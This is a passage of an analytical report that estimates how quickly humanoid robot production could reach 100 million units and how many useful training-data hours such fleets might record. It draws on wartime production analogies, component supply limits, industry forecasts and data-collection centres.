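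Denain and Rivière do not trust a simple extrapolation of the humanoid trend, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that market is unlikely to grow into the millions. They put more weight on the trend for four-legged robots, which companies buy for inspection and security. Makers produced about 81,000 of those in 2025, and output doubled every ten months. Still, they give the humanoid trend some weight, because that growth came before anyone had invested much in automated production lines or better supply chains. Humanoid shipments in 2026 have grown only a little more slowly than the trend.

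To estimate the effect of a shock, they look at wars and compare how fast output grew each year before and after. In the table, a growth figure of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column is the second growth figure divided by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
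| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. This leaves out the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

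They assume that humanoid growth slows to a doubling every nine months, or 2.52-fold a year, by the end of 2027, when production is about 200,000 a year and the shock arrives. Multiplying 2.52 by the range of 1.4 to 2.2 gives yearly growth of 3.5-fold to 5.5-fold, which multiplies output by 44 to 170 over three years. Production would reach 9 to 34 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, close to the 10 to 30 million they report.

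The starting point of 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 looks reasonable so far. In the third quarter of 2026, makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. To reach 200,000, that rate would have to double every ten months, which is slower than recent growth.

It is harder to judge whether wartime production is a good guide. A robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost might attract more money than any weapon did. But investors can't order car companies to stop making cars, as a wartime government can.

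### Factories and floor space

Even with unlimited money, companies need factories before they can build robots. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is no object, though 10 to 12 months is usual. Western companies normally need two years or more to build a new plant, but they can convert a car factory in six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

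Companies that have to raise money and find customers may take longer. Unitree allows two years to build its planned factory, which could make 75,000 humanoids and 115,000 four-legged robots a year. The six-to-nine-month figure therefore applies after a demand shock.

To find out how much factory space the world would need, Denain and Rivière look at RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year there. They assume it will manage 60% of that:

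6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet = about 0.09 robots per square foot per year

Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year. At RoboFab's assumed density, building 10 million humanoids a year would need around 110 million square feet of factory space, about as much as 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas have.

This calculation assumes output that RoboFab hasn't reached. It currently makes 150 to 500 robots a year, and with the space it uses to make 500, the same 10 million robots would need 1.4 billion square feet. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, since a new factory leaves much of its space underused. The similarity to car plants makes the 0.09 figure more believable, but no one has run a humanoid factory at that density.

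Labour is less of an obstacle. Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 factories would take 40,000 construction workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 people to operate. Staffing the factories at the same ratio of people to floor space as RoboFab, which plans to employ 500 people, would take almost 800,000, but Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need far fewer people per robot. Most of the jobs do not need advanced skills, so companies could train workers while the buildings go up.

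### The shortage of reducers

The assembled factories would soon run out of parts. Denain and Rivière compared the number of each part in a humanoid with the number the world makes in a year. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. A million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras.

Reducers are the scarcest. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot joint needs a gearbox that gives up speed for torque. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 of these. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, cycloidal ones are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit in wrists and fingers. The design that Denain and Rivière use has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, which gives the ceiling directly:

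3 million planetary reducers a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

2 million cycloidal reducers a year ÷ 4 per robot = 500,000 robots a year

Suppliers make about 12 million strain wave gears a year, enough for a million humanoids. The practical limit is lower than any of these ceilings, because reaching them would require robot makers to buy the world's entire supply and leave nothing for factory arms or other machines.

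At the third-quarter pace of 64,000 a year, humanoids of this design would use about an eighth of the world's supply of planetary reducers, so the shortage is not yet limiting production. Meeting Tesla's target of 20,000 a week would take about twice the world's supply. Tesla may use different gears or make its own, but someone still has to build the capacity by the end of 2027.

The robot in the calculation has fairly simple hands, and better ones would make the shortage worse. According to Denain and Rivière, the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if many companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. These reducers would be tiny gears, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of them. Denain and Rivière point out that robots with simple grippers can do precise work, and that warehouses may not need fingers.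 However, a robot with simple grippers cannot record what fingers do, and Goldberg argues that the data shortage is worst for dexterity.

Other parts would run short after reducers. Current supply of torque sensors would support about 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws 1.5 million and servo motors about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière think the real ceilings are probably higher, because public data is poor. By these figures, making 100 million humanoids in one year would take about 80 times the current supply of torque sensors and about 22 times the current supply of servo motors.

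No physical limit stops suppliers from making many more reducers. Makers must hold micrometre tolerances, but they don't need clean rooms, and Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting low margins. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

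Trade policy could hold back some countries more than others. In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, along with related parts (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026). Chinese companies ship almost all the world's humanoids, and their suppliers are close by. American makers may have to build a new supply chain while China expands its existing one.

### Three possible rates for the end of 2030

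Denain and Rivière use these limits to forecast annual production by the end of 2030. If the shock comes at the end of 2027, companies will spend much of 2028 building factories and expanding parts supply, which leaves about two years of full-speed growth. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable", and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of factories open on time. Anything above 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

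These are all production rates at the end of the period, and the fleet would be smaller than they suggest. If output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, makers would build about 7.5 million robots in those three years. If output rose to only 1.5 million a year, they would build about 2 million. Denain and Rivière expect a slow start, which would make both totals lower.

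The forecast also assumes that robots have become useful, which is close to assuming that a plan to gather training data has already succeeded. If robots need the data before they can do most manual work, the fleet has to grow before the demand shock, and neither Goldberg's working robots nor Musk's academy would create demand on the scale Denain and Rivière have in mind. A shock at the end of 2027 would more likely come from progress made with smaller fleets, simulation or human video, and the 100 million robots would be built afterwards.

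### Could car factories make a billion a year?

Benjamin Todd's estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* is much higher, with demand eventually reaching about a billion robots a year. He also imagines robots that can replace workers. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each when he wrote, and he assumes each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings would bring the price to around $10,000. With robots working day and night, he expects their total cost to eventually fall below a dollar an hour, which would be low enough to create this demand.

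He then asks how many robots the car industry could build if it switched products:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each | 135 billion kg |
| Divided by 80 kg per robot | 1.7 billion robots |
| Half of that, for losses in conversion | 840 million, or roughly 1 billion |

Todd thinks the switch could take less than five years, because American car companies converted to making tanks and planes within a few years during the Second World War.

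The disagreement with Denain and Rivière is over how many robots can replace a car. A car weighs as much as 19 robots, and Todd's 50% discount reduces that to about nine. But the floor space used to make one car would produce only about 0.9 robots. If car plants make 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, the industry's 90 million cars require about 900 million square feet. At 0.09 robots per square foot, that space would produce about 80 million humanoids a year. Converting half of it would produce 40 million.

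Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Converting by weight would also imply that car factories could make 675 billion 200-gram phones a year. Much of a car's weight is in large pieces of metal that a press can shape quickly, while an 80-kilogram humanoid contains dozens of motors, gears and sensors that workers or machines have to fit and calibrate one by one. An estimate based on floor space partly accounts for this because it reflects how long products spend on the line. That estimate may still be too pessimistic, since a humanoid takes up less room than a car and a mature factory could be denser than RoboFab. But making nine robots in the space needed for one car would require a tenfold improvement on a density that RoboFab has not yet reached.

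A commenter on Todd's essay objected that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck, because car factories depend on whole regions of suppliers and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The commenter's estimate that humanoids would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production is only a guess, but the figures for reducers support the rest of the objection. Building a billion humanoids a year with six planetary reducers each would require 6 billion reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes annually now, and converted car plants would not supply them.

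Todd allows for much of this, saying that some input, such as a particular sensor, could hold up production, and that growth would probably take much longer without car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if production doubles every year. Starting from the 54,000 robots expected for 2026, it would take about 14 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended the five-year figure in a comment on Todd's estimate. As he remembered it, production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in a year or two early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that humanoid production could grow in the same way from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. But two years of tenfold growth and three of doubling would raise production from 10,000 a year to only 8 million. Reaching a billion would need tenfold growth every year,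 and Todd replied that the war effort did not quite achieve that. From the expected 2026 figure, the pattern Kokotajlo described would give about 43 million a year after five years, about the same as converting half the car industry by floor space.

Kokotajlo expects production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year if superintelligent AI directs the whole effort and governments waive the usual rules. Todd guesses that such help could make growth two to ten times as fast as anything in the past. Denain and Rivière leave out both superintelligence and robots that build robots, although they expect such robots to speed up production after the first few waves. None of these guesses can be tested against a historical case.

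### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect the physical work to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how soon robots could replace people in running an economy. Lee says it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to "100 million or a billion" affordable robots that are easy to repair.

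Lee starts counting when somebody has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, and he thinks current humanoids are nowhere near that. His main evidence is Starship, a delivery robot company he had written about six years earlier. Its small wheeled robots carried lunches around a university campus and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits slowed its expansion.

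Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, asked Lee whether he would change his mind if the number of good robots were clearly doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way. But a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is no use to a business, and he thinks nobody can predict when robots will stop breaking down that often. Cotra suspects that software limits the robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful, and the scale-up could start much sooner than Lee expects.

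Most market researchers' sales forecasts assume no demand shock. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to reach half a million a year by 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts over 510,000. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 a year in China alone by then, according to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). That figure counts only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that companies make for themselves, so most of Tesla's first robots would not count under the same rule.

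These forecasts can change quickly. In mid-2026 Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). The main doubt is whether there will be enough demand. In a Fortune article (2026), one observer says companies cannot really go into mass production without demand, and Morgan Stanley notes that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's orders in 2025.

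An often-repeated forecast, usually credited to Bank of America, is that 3 billion humanoids will exist by 2060. This is the size of the fleet, so it can't be compared directly with forecasts of yearly sales, but the two are compatible. If makers produced 500,000 robots in 2030 and raised output by 27% every year, they would have made about 3 billion by the end of 2060. Output would have to grow faster to replace the robots that wore out.

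### When the total passes 100 million

The last step is to add up production year by year. If output doubles every year after 2030 and rises smoothly, the total is:

robots built after 2030 = *R* × (2^*t* − 1) ÷ 0.693

*R* is the production rate at the end of 2030, *t* is the number of years since then, and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If *R* is 10 million a year, the total reaches 100 million when 2^*t* is 7.93, so *t* is almost exactly three years.

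The table also shows what happens if output grows by 30% a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, or stops growing. The first three rates come from Denain and Rivière's bands, and the last rate is close to the market forecasts.

| Rate at the end of 2030 | Doubling every year | Growing 30% a year | No further growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million a year | End of 2033 | Late 2035 | End of 2040 |
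| 5 million a year | Late 2034 | End of 2037 | End of 2050 |
| 1.5 million a year | Mid-2036 | Early 2042 | 2097 |
| 0.5 million a year | Early 2038 | Early 2046 | 2230 |

Counting the robots built before the end of 2030 would make the dates in the doubling column at most a few weeks earlier. If the demand shock came later, the dates in the first three rows would be later by about the same amount.

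If output keeps doubling every year, starting 20 times smaller delays the result by only about four years, so growth after 2030 matters more than the production rate makers reach by then. But doubling gets harder as the industry grows. In every row of that column, makers are producing 70 to 80 million humanoids a year by the time the total reaches 100 million. That would take about 150 times the current output of planetary reducers and, at RoboFab's assumed density, nearly as much floor space as the world's car factories. Tesla more than doubled its car production in many individual years, but from a much smaller base. The dates in the first column are therefore closer to the earliest plausible dates than to a central forecast.

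Tesla alone would take about 96 years to build 100 million robots at 20,000 a week, the rate it has announced for Fremont. If its Texas plant reached 10 million a year, that plant could build 100 million in the ten years after reaching that rate.

These totals count every robot built, including those that have worn out. Todd assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years. If output doubles every year, the working fleet reaches 100 million at most about two months after the total does, because most of the robots are new. If output grows by 30% a year, the delay is roughly one to two years. If output stops growing, the fleet can never be larger than three years' production. Factories making 10 million robots a year would then keep at most 30 million at work, and maintaining a fleet of 100 million would take about 33 million new robots every year.

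## How fast could the robots be put to work, and how many hours would they record?

The number of hours a fleet of humanoids records depends on who owns the robots and how they use them, because a robot can sit idle after it ships if no one has work for it, or work for years without saving any training data. So far, most owners have wanted humanoids for shows, research and greeting visitors.

### What the robots shipped in 2026 do

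Counterpoint Research counted 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and sorted them by use. Xataka's *Los envíos de robots humanoides se han triplicado* (2026) gives the exact shares, and the last column of the table shows each share multiplied by the total.

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
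| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Other | 2.7% | 600 |

A robot on a stage repeats a routine and rarely handles anything, so the hours it records are of little use for training. The second row is the only one in which people buy robots mainly for data or research, and it probably includes many laboratory robots that stand idle while their software is rewritten. Service robots may record more training data than their label suggests, since Counterpoint describes unmanned pharmacies and other shops as vital places for gathering it.

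There is no public count of the hours all these robots record, so the recording times here are guesses. If half of the data and research robots record five hours a day, the manufacturing and logistics robots record three, and the rest record nothing, the average for all 22,000 is about 1.2 hours a day.

Other firms divide the market differently. IDC (2026) put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global put more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 in industrial and commercial uses, up from about 50% a year earlier. In Counterpoint's count, manufacturing, logistics and service make up only 37%, but adding entertainment robots would bring the total to 70%. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint may therefore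 disagree mostly about whether a robot rented out for a show is in commercial use. Such a robot earns money but doesn't learn much about handling objects.

According to Gizmochina, Counterpoint forecast in January 2026 that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and car companies would take 72% of new capacity. At the third-quarter shipping rate, the total will pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027. The 72% forecast looks much harder to meet, because the share going to factories and warehouses would have to quadruple.

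### Robots bought to collect data

Robots start recording soonest when they are bought for that purpose. In China, public money pays for centres where workers steer robots through tasks and record the results. By mid-2026, 64 of these centres were open and 20 more were under construction. Robot makers benefit as suppliers. Counterpoint reports that Leju, the fifth-largest maker, has placed its Kuavo humanoids in several data and training centres.

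A collection centre doesn't have to find customers or persuade a factory to change its production line. But if it relies on teleoperation, it needs an operator for every robot that is recording. After breaks, setup and failed recordings, an operator might get five recorded hours out of an eight-hour shift, or 25 hours in a five-day week. That figure is a guess, but at that rate a robot recording 12 hours a day, seven days a week, would need 3.4 operators. A centre with 100 robots could hire enough people, but 100 million robots would need about 340 million operators, close to a tenth of the world's workforce, so a fleet of that size would have to run mostly without people steering it.

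Tesla's Optimus Academy is an attempt to do that. Musk says 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise many different tasks there and feed the results into the next version of the model, according to Teslarati. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robots also learn from watching factory workers, from demonstrations by a dedicated collection team and from internet videos of people. In the Academy they would then attempt tasks themselves and learn from their successes and failures.

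The Academy is still a plan, and cash.ch's *Musk schwärmt nach Tesla-Gewinneinbruch von Robotern* (2026) describes it as one. Tesla's summary of its third-quarter update, which ETV Bharat reproduces, announces the start of production in Fremont but does not mention the Academy. The 10,000 to 20,000 figure comes from Musk's remarks on the call with investors. Without production figures from Tesla, outsiders can't tell how many robots are practising now, if any.

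If Tesla builds the Academy, its 20,000 robots will be more than three times the number of humanoids that all makers shipped for data and research in the first half of 2026. Tesla's Fremont factory would make that many in a week at its target rate, but Musk says reaching that rate will take at least a year. He expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027.

Tesla can probably afford this. At $100,000 each, the price Todd gives for a humanoid, the Academy's 20,000 robots would cost $2 billion. That is a tenth of the capital spending of about $20 billion that 易 reports Tesla expects in 2026. Tesla would also have to pay for electricity, repairs and the staff who put the objects back after each attempt.

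### Robots that record while they work

Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the best-documented job for a humanoid so far, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot picked sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, where industrial robots welded them. It had to put parts within 5 millimetres of the right position in two seconds and finish each cycle in 84 seconds. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours of running time.

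Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots shared those 1,250 hours. Over the 11-month pilot, that is about 1.9 hours per robot per day, counting weekends.

The low average is partly due to the slow start. Figure AI also describes the running time as six months of daily operation. At ten hours a shift and five shifts a week, 1,250 hours would take 25 weeks, which would fit that description if one robot worked at a time while the other was a spare. If so, the job produced about seven hours of running time per calendar day once it was under way. For a fleet, the average of 1.9 hours is the better guide because it counts the months of testing and the spare robots, which also have to be built.

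Loading 90,000 parts three at a time takes 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at 84 seconds each. The other 550 of the 1,250 running hours must have gone on slower cycles, stoppages or waiting for the line. Figure AI tracked how often a person had to pause or reset the robot, with a target of zero per shift, but it doesn't report the results or how many of the 1,250 hours it saved for training.

Starting work at a new site also takes time. BMW Group puts each supplier's robot through an assessment on paper, laboratory tests, a trial in the plant and finally a pilot. Hexagon, a maker of measuring equipment, unveiled its wheeled humanoid AEON in June 2025. BMW first tried it in its Leipzig plant that December, planned another trial for April 2026 and scheduled the pilot for that summer. The pilot would start about a year after the unveiling, even though BMW wants humanoids to succeed. Later sites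 should go faster, and BMW says the move from laboratory to production line in Spartanburg was faster than it expected.

Robots can also become obsolete before they have recorded much. At BMW, Figure 02's forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure AI redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03. The company then began retiring the entire Figure 02 fleet. Early humanoid robots may therefore be retired before their motors and gears wear out.

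Ambi Robotics has far more working hours, though its parcel sorters are not humanoids and grip with suction cups. Satish, Mahler and Goldberg report in *PRIME-1* that by January 2025 the company had deployed over 80 sorting machines and collected over 200,000 hours of production data. At 24 hours a day, 200,000 hours is 22.8 robot-years, which confirms that Goldberg's figure of 22 years of data in four calendar years counts 24-hour days.

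The same 200,000 hours over four years is roughly 137 hours a day for the whole fleet, or 1.7 hours a day per machine if all 80 were there from the beginning. If the fleet instead grew steadily from nothing to 80, it averaged 40 machines, and each recorded about 3.4 hours a day. By February 2026 the total had passed 250,000 hours, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Both totals are rounded, but an extra 50,000 hours in just over a year is again about 1.7 hours a day for each of 80 machines.

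Such low figures seem to come from a lack of parcels to sort or staff on shift, rather than from breakdowns. Ambi Robotics claims more than 99.9% uptime in a press release carried by AM 920 The Answer, *Ambi Robotics Expands AmbiOS Physical AI Platform with AI Skill Suite*. If that is even roughly right, the machines are ready to run for most of the hours they stand idle. A humanoid in a similar job would stand idle for the same reasons, however well it was built.

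### Permission to record, and permission to import

Working robots film the people around them. In the European Union, footage of identifiable people is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for keeping it. Regulators also doubt that employees can freely consent when their employer asks. German works councils have a legal say over equipment that can monitor staff, which would probably include a robot with cameras. These rules don't forbid recording, and a company can blur faces or save only what happens near the robot's hands, but someone has to settle the terms at each site.

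Employers may also object, since the footage could reveal how they make their products, but they may agree to share it if they get something in return. SiliconANGLE reports that once one of Ambi's robots has learned to handle an odd parcel, the company's software updates all its other robots, so a customer benefits from data recorded at other depots. After an earlier trial of Figure 02, BMW Group said it would keep working with Figure on capturing data and training.

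Homes have the variety of objects and rooms that Goldberg says a general-purpose robot needs, but they are harder to record in because they also contain children, guests and medicine cabinets. A household's consent doesn't cover its visitors. Tesla's first outside customers will probably be industrial companies with dangerous or repetitive jobs, with homes coming later, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Data from homes would then arrive late, unless collectors build imitation kitchens or pay families to take part.

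Trade rules affect which countries get the robots. Companies outside China shipped only 3% of the humanoids in the first half of 2026, or fewer than 600 robots, according to a Smart Analytics Global count reported by TechRepublic. If the American import ban of July 2026 stops a laboratory or warehouse from buying a Chinese model, the buyer has very few alternatives, at least until Tesla and Figure deliver more.

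The restrictions could affect research first. Counterpoint says Unitree has a competitive edge in research and education, mainly because of its G1, the robot Ze and colleagues used to fold towels. Tesla could also be affected through its suppliers. Teslarati reports that in September Tesla certified the Chinese companies Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua as mass-production partners for Optimus parts. If the restrictions were extended to those parts, Tesla could take longer to fill the Academy with robots.

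A ban in one country doesn't necessarily reduce the hours recorded worldwide, because manufacturers can sell the robots elsewhere, but it does affect who has the data. If Chinese centres and factories record most of the hours and keep the data to themselves, American developers will have to rely more on their own smaller fleets or on data that doesn't come from robots.

### A range for recorded hours

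Battery life is the first limit on how long a robot can run each day. Unitree advertises about two hours per charge for the G1. Assuming recharging takes another hour, the robot can run for at most 16 hours a day. Swapping batteries would recover most of the lost time. Figure 03 charges wirelessly, and in a BMW Group release (2026), its maker's chief executive, Brett Adcock, describes this as a way to keep the robot available for more of the day.

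Heat and wear further reduce recording time. The motors in Ze and colleagues' robot overheated after it handled three towels. Figure AI reports "minimal hardware failures" at BMW but gives no number. Recording time is also limited by things unrelated to the robot, such as the end of a shift, an operator's break, a stopped line or a customer who won't allow recording.

The table combines these into three cases. Hours per day are averages over every robot in the fleet and every day of the year.

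| Case | How it is calculated | Hours a day | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Both BMW robots over the whole pilot, or Ambi's machines at the lower estimate | 2 | 730 |
| Middle | Ten-hour shifts, five days in seven, running 85% of the time, with 85% of that recorded | 5 | 1,830 |
| High | 24 hours, less a third for charging and a quarter of the rest for repairs, cooling and resetting | 12 | 4,380 |

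The low case uses measured totals, but it assumes that BMW's robots and Ambi's machines saved data from every hour they ran. Both 85% values in the middle case and the quarter in the high case are guesses.

The high case fits a place like the Academy, where Tesla owns the robots and can run them at night. Under the earlier assumption, a collection centre would get about 3.6 hours a day from each robot with one shift of operators, and about seven with two. The low and middle cases are more realistic for robots that customers own. If half the customers refused to let the maker keep any recordings, the middle case would fall to about three hours, even if the others recorded everything.

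Even in the high case, a robot records for only half the year. None of the cases discounts repeated work, so all 30,000 BMW cycles count in full, although they were the same job.

### The circularity

Robots in collection centres and the Academy can gather data without customers, but only on a limited scale. A hundred million robots would cost $1 trillion even at Todd's eventual price of $10,000 each, and no company would spend that just to collect data. Customers would have to buy nearly all of them, but making robots good enough to sell in such numbers may require much of the data that the fleet was supposed to collect.

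This problem already affects sales. An observer quoted by Fortune describes humanoids as expensive to produce, fragile and dependent on highly structured settings. China had more than 140 humanoid makers and over 330 models in 2025, and its government warned of a possible bubble because commercial uses were lagging. Musk has told investors not to expect large Optimus sales in 2027. 易 adds that robots have not yet reliably become able to do more work as more of them are built.

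The problem grows with the number of hours needed. If a million useful hours were enough, the centres and laboratories could plausibly collect them with the robots they already have, and customers could wait for the result. Collecting 877 million hours would take far more robots, and at some point the robots would have to start paying for themselves.

In reply, Goldberg proposes starting the data flywheel with one narrow paying job, in which the objects vary but the setting stays much the same. Ambi shows how this can work without a fleet. Satish and colleagues explain that the company trained its early robots largely in simulation, so it could sell them before it had much real data. Once at work, the robots collected the data for a model called PRIME-1. Compared with Ambi's previous best models, PRIME-1 cut errors by 19% in judging depth and by 16% in predicting which grasps would succeed.

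Human help also makes robots worth using while they still make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are cheap to fix. Ambi's sorters drop a package a few times an hour, and a person deals with it. People guide Waymo's driverless taxis remotely when the cars meet something unfamiliar. If a robot needs three minutes of help in an hour, one person can help about 20 robots. A hundred million robots running at once would then need five million helpers on duty, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of operators that full teleoperation would require.

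Extending the robots to new kinds of work is harder. Ambi has moved from sorting parcels to stacking them, which Goldberg describes as a very different skill, and now licenses software for inspecting and placing objects. But Satish and colleagues also found that a model pretrained on public images from other settings had 23% more error in judging depth than one pretrained on Ambi's own images. This suggests that data from one workplace is less useful in another, and that a fleet doing many jobs would have to collect some new data for each.

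A second difficulty is that the jobs easiest to start with often suit other machines better. A suction gripper on a fixed arm can sort parcels without legs or fingers. In BMW's body shop, industrial arms already did the welding and wheeled robots brought nearly all the supplies, which left the humanoid to load the parts. A humanoid's advantage is that it can change jobs, but only once it has learned several. Narrow jobs could therefore pay for a lot of robot data without putting many humanoids to work.

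Figure is now trying to expand into other kinds of work with the same kind of body. In June 2026 BMW Group announced that Figure 03 would start a logistics job at Spartanburg, taking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The parts arrive less neatly than in the welding job. BMW says the task is common in car plants, so success could lead to many more placements. A good test of Goldberg's plan is whether the new job needs much less new data than the first one did. If it doesn't, someone will have to pay for another round of data collection before each new group of customers buys any robots.

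## How much of what a fleet records is useful for training?

The estimates of recorded hours include repeated work, which lowers the share that is useful for training. Failed attempts can lower it further, depending on the training method, because only some methods can use them.

### Attempts that produce nothing usable

*China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a data collection centre in Liuzhou, in southern China. A dozen trainers wearing headsets guide some of the centre's 100 or more humanoids through tasks such as sorting crates and packing noodles. A novice trainer might need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer might need 50.

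If every attempt took the same time, only 0.3% of a novice's hours and 2% of an experienced trainer's would be usable. But the story doesn't define an attempt or a usable movement, and a failed grab may take much less time than a finished task. People's Daily Online's *Robot 'interns' hit the factory floor in S China's Guangxi* reports that a Liuzhou centre with 120 robots, apparently the same one, generates tens of thousands of "training data points" a day. These can't be usable movements if the other figures are right. Even 10,000 usable movements would take experienced trainers 500,000 attempts, so a dozen of them working eight hours would each have to make an attempt every 0.7 seconds.

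At the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center in Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots and produce about 100 usable hours a day, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026). Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* describes one trainer there who gets about three and a half usable hours from an eight-hour day. He spends the rest correcting movements and repeating trials.

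The two reports don't quite agree, since 70 trainers at three and a half hours each would produce 245 hours, and even one trainer per robot would produce 161 hours. Some trainers may be off on any given day, or video reviewers may reject more recordings later.

Both figures are shares of the working day, but the formula uses a share of recorded hours. If a collection centre records five hours per shift, as guessed earlier, three and a half usable hours would be 70% of the recorded time, and the Wuhan average of 2.2 hours per robot would be 43%. A centre in Cixi, in eastern China, seems to expect a similar yield. Xinhua's *In pics* (2026) puts its capacity at over 30,000 hours a year from 40 robots, or about two hours per robot per day, but the centre opened only in May and has not yet shown that it can reach that rate.

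Some of the waste is avoidable. In *RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people recorded demonstrations with a handheld gripper attached to a phone. The phone warned them when it lost track of its position or they made a movement the robot couldn't copy. In a room with few visual features to track, 15 of 50 recordings made without these warnings had serious position errors, compared with none of another 50 made with them.

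The value of the usable recordings is less clear. The Liuzhou centre hopes to sell its data to factories, but three of its staff told Reuters that it has no clear path to profit, partly because the data sells for low prices. The market is very young, so prices may be a poor guide to long-term value, but they are some evidence that buyers can't yet do much with the recordings.

### Repetition

Additional good recordings also become less useful as the total grows. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, the robot succeeded at folding clothes 34% of the time with 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% with 120 hours, then stopped improving. With 160 hours, or 8,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 82% of the time, and the two-point drop could easily be chance.

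If loading sheet metal at BMW also stopped improving at 120 hours, more than 90% of the 1,250 hours that Figure's robots ran there added nothing to the skill. Improvement might have stopped sooner, because metal parts, unlike shirts, keep their shape. The later hours could still include useful examples of problems, such as a bent part or a jammed fixture. If one cycle in 1,000 had such a problem, the 30,000 cycles would include 30 of them. The developers would want the recordings of those cycles and could delete most of the rest.

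This kind of saturation applies to one task under similar conditions. The pretraining curves that kept rising up to 20,000 hours came from mixtures of many tasks, so they don't contradict the folding result. A fleet can keep recording useful hours if it keeps finding new tasks, places and objects.

### Variety

Lin, Hu and colleagues found in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) that new environments and objects improved a robot's performance in unfamiliar conditions more than further demonstrations in the same place did.

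Later experiments support this but suggest that variety also has diminishing returns. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks, using 16 types of object in four environments. For two of the tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, they trained 76 policies on different combinations of objects and demonstrations and tested each policy on 16 new objects in a new environment.

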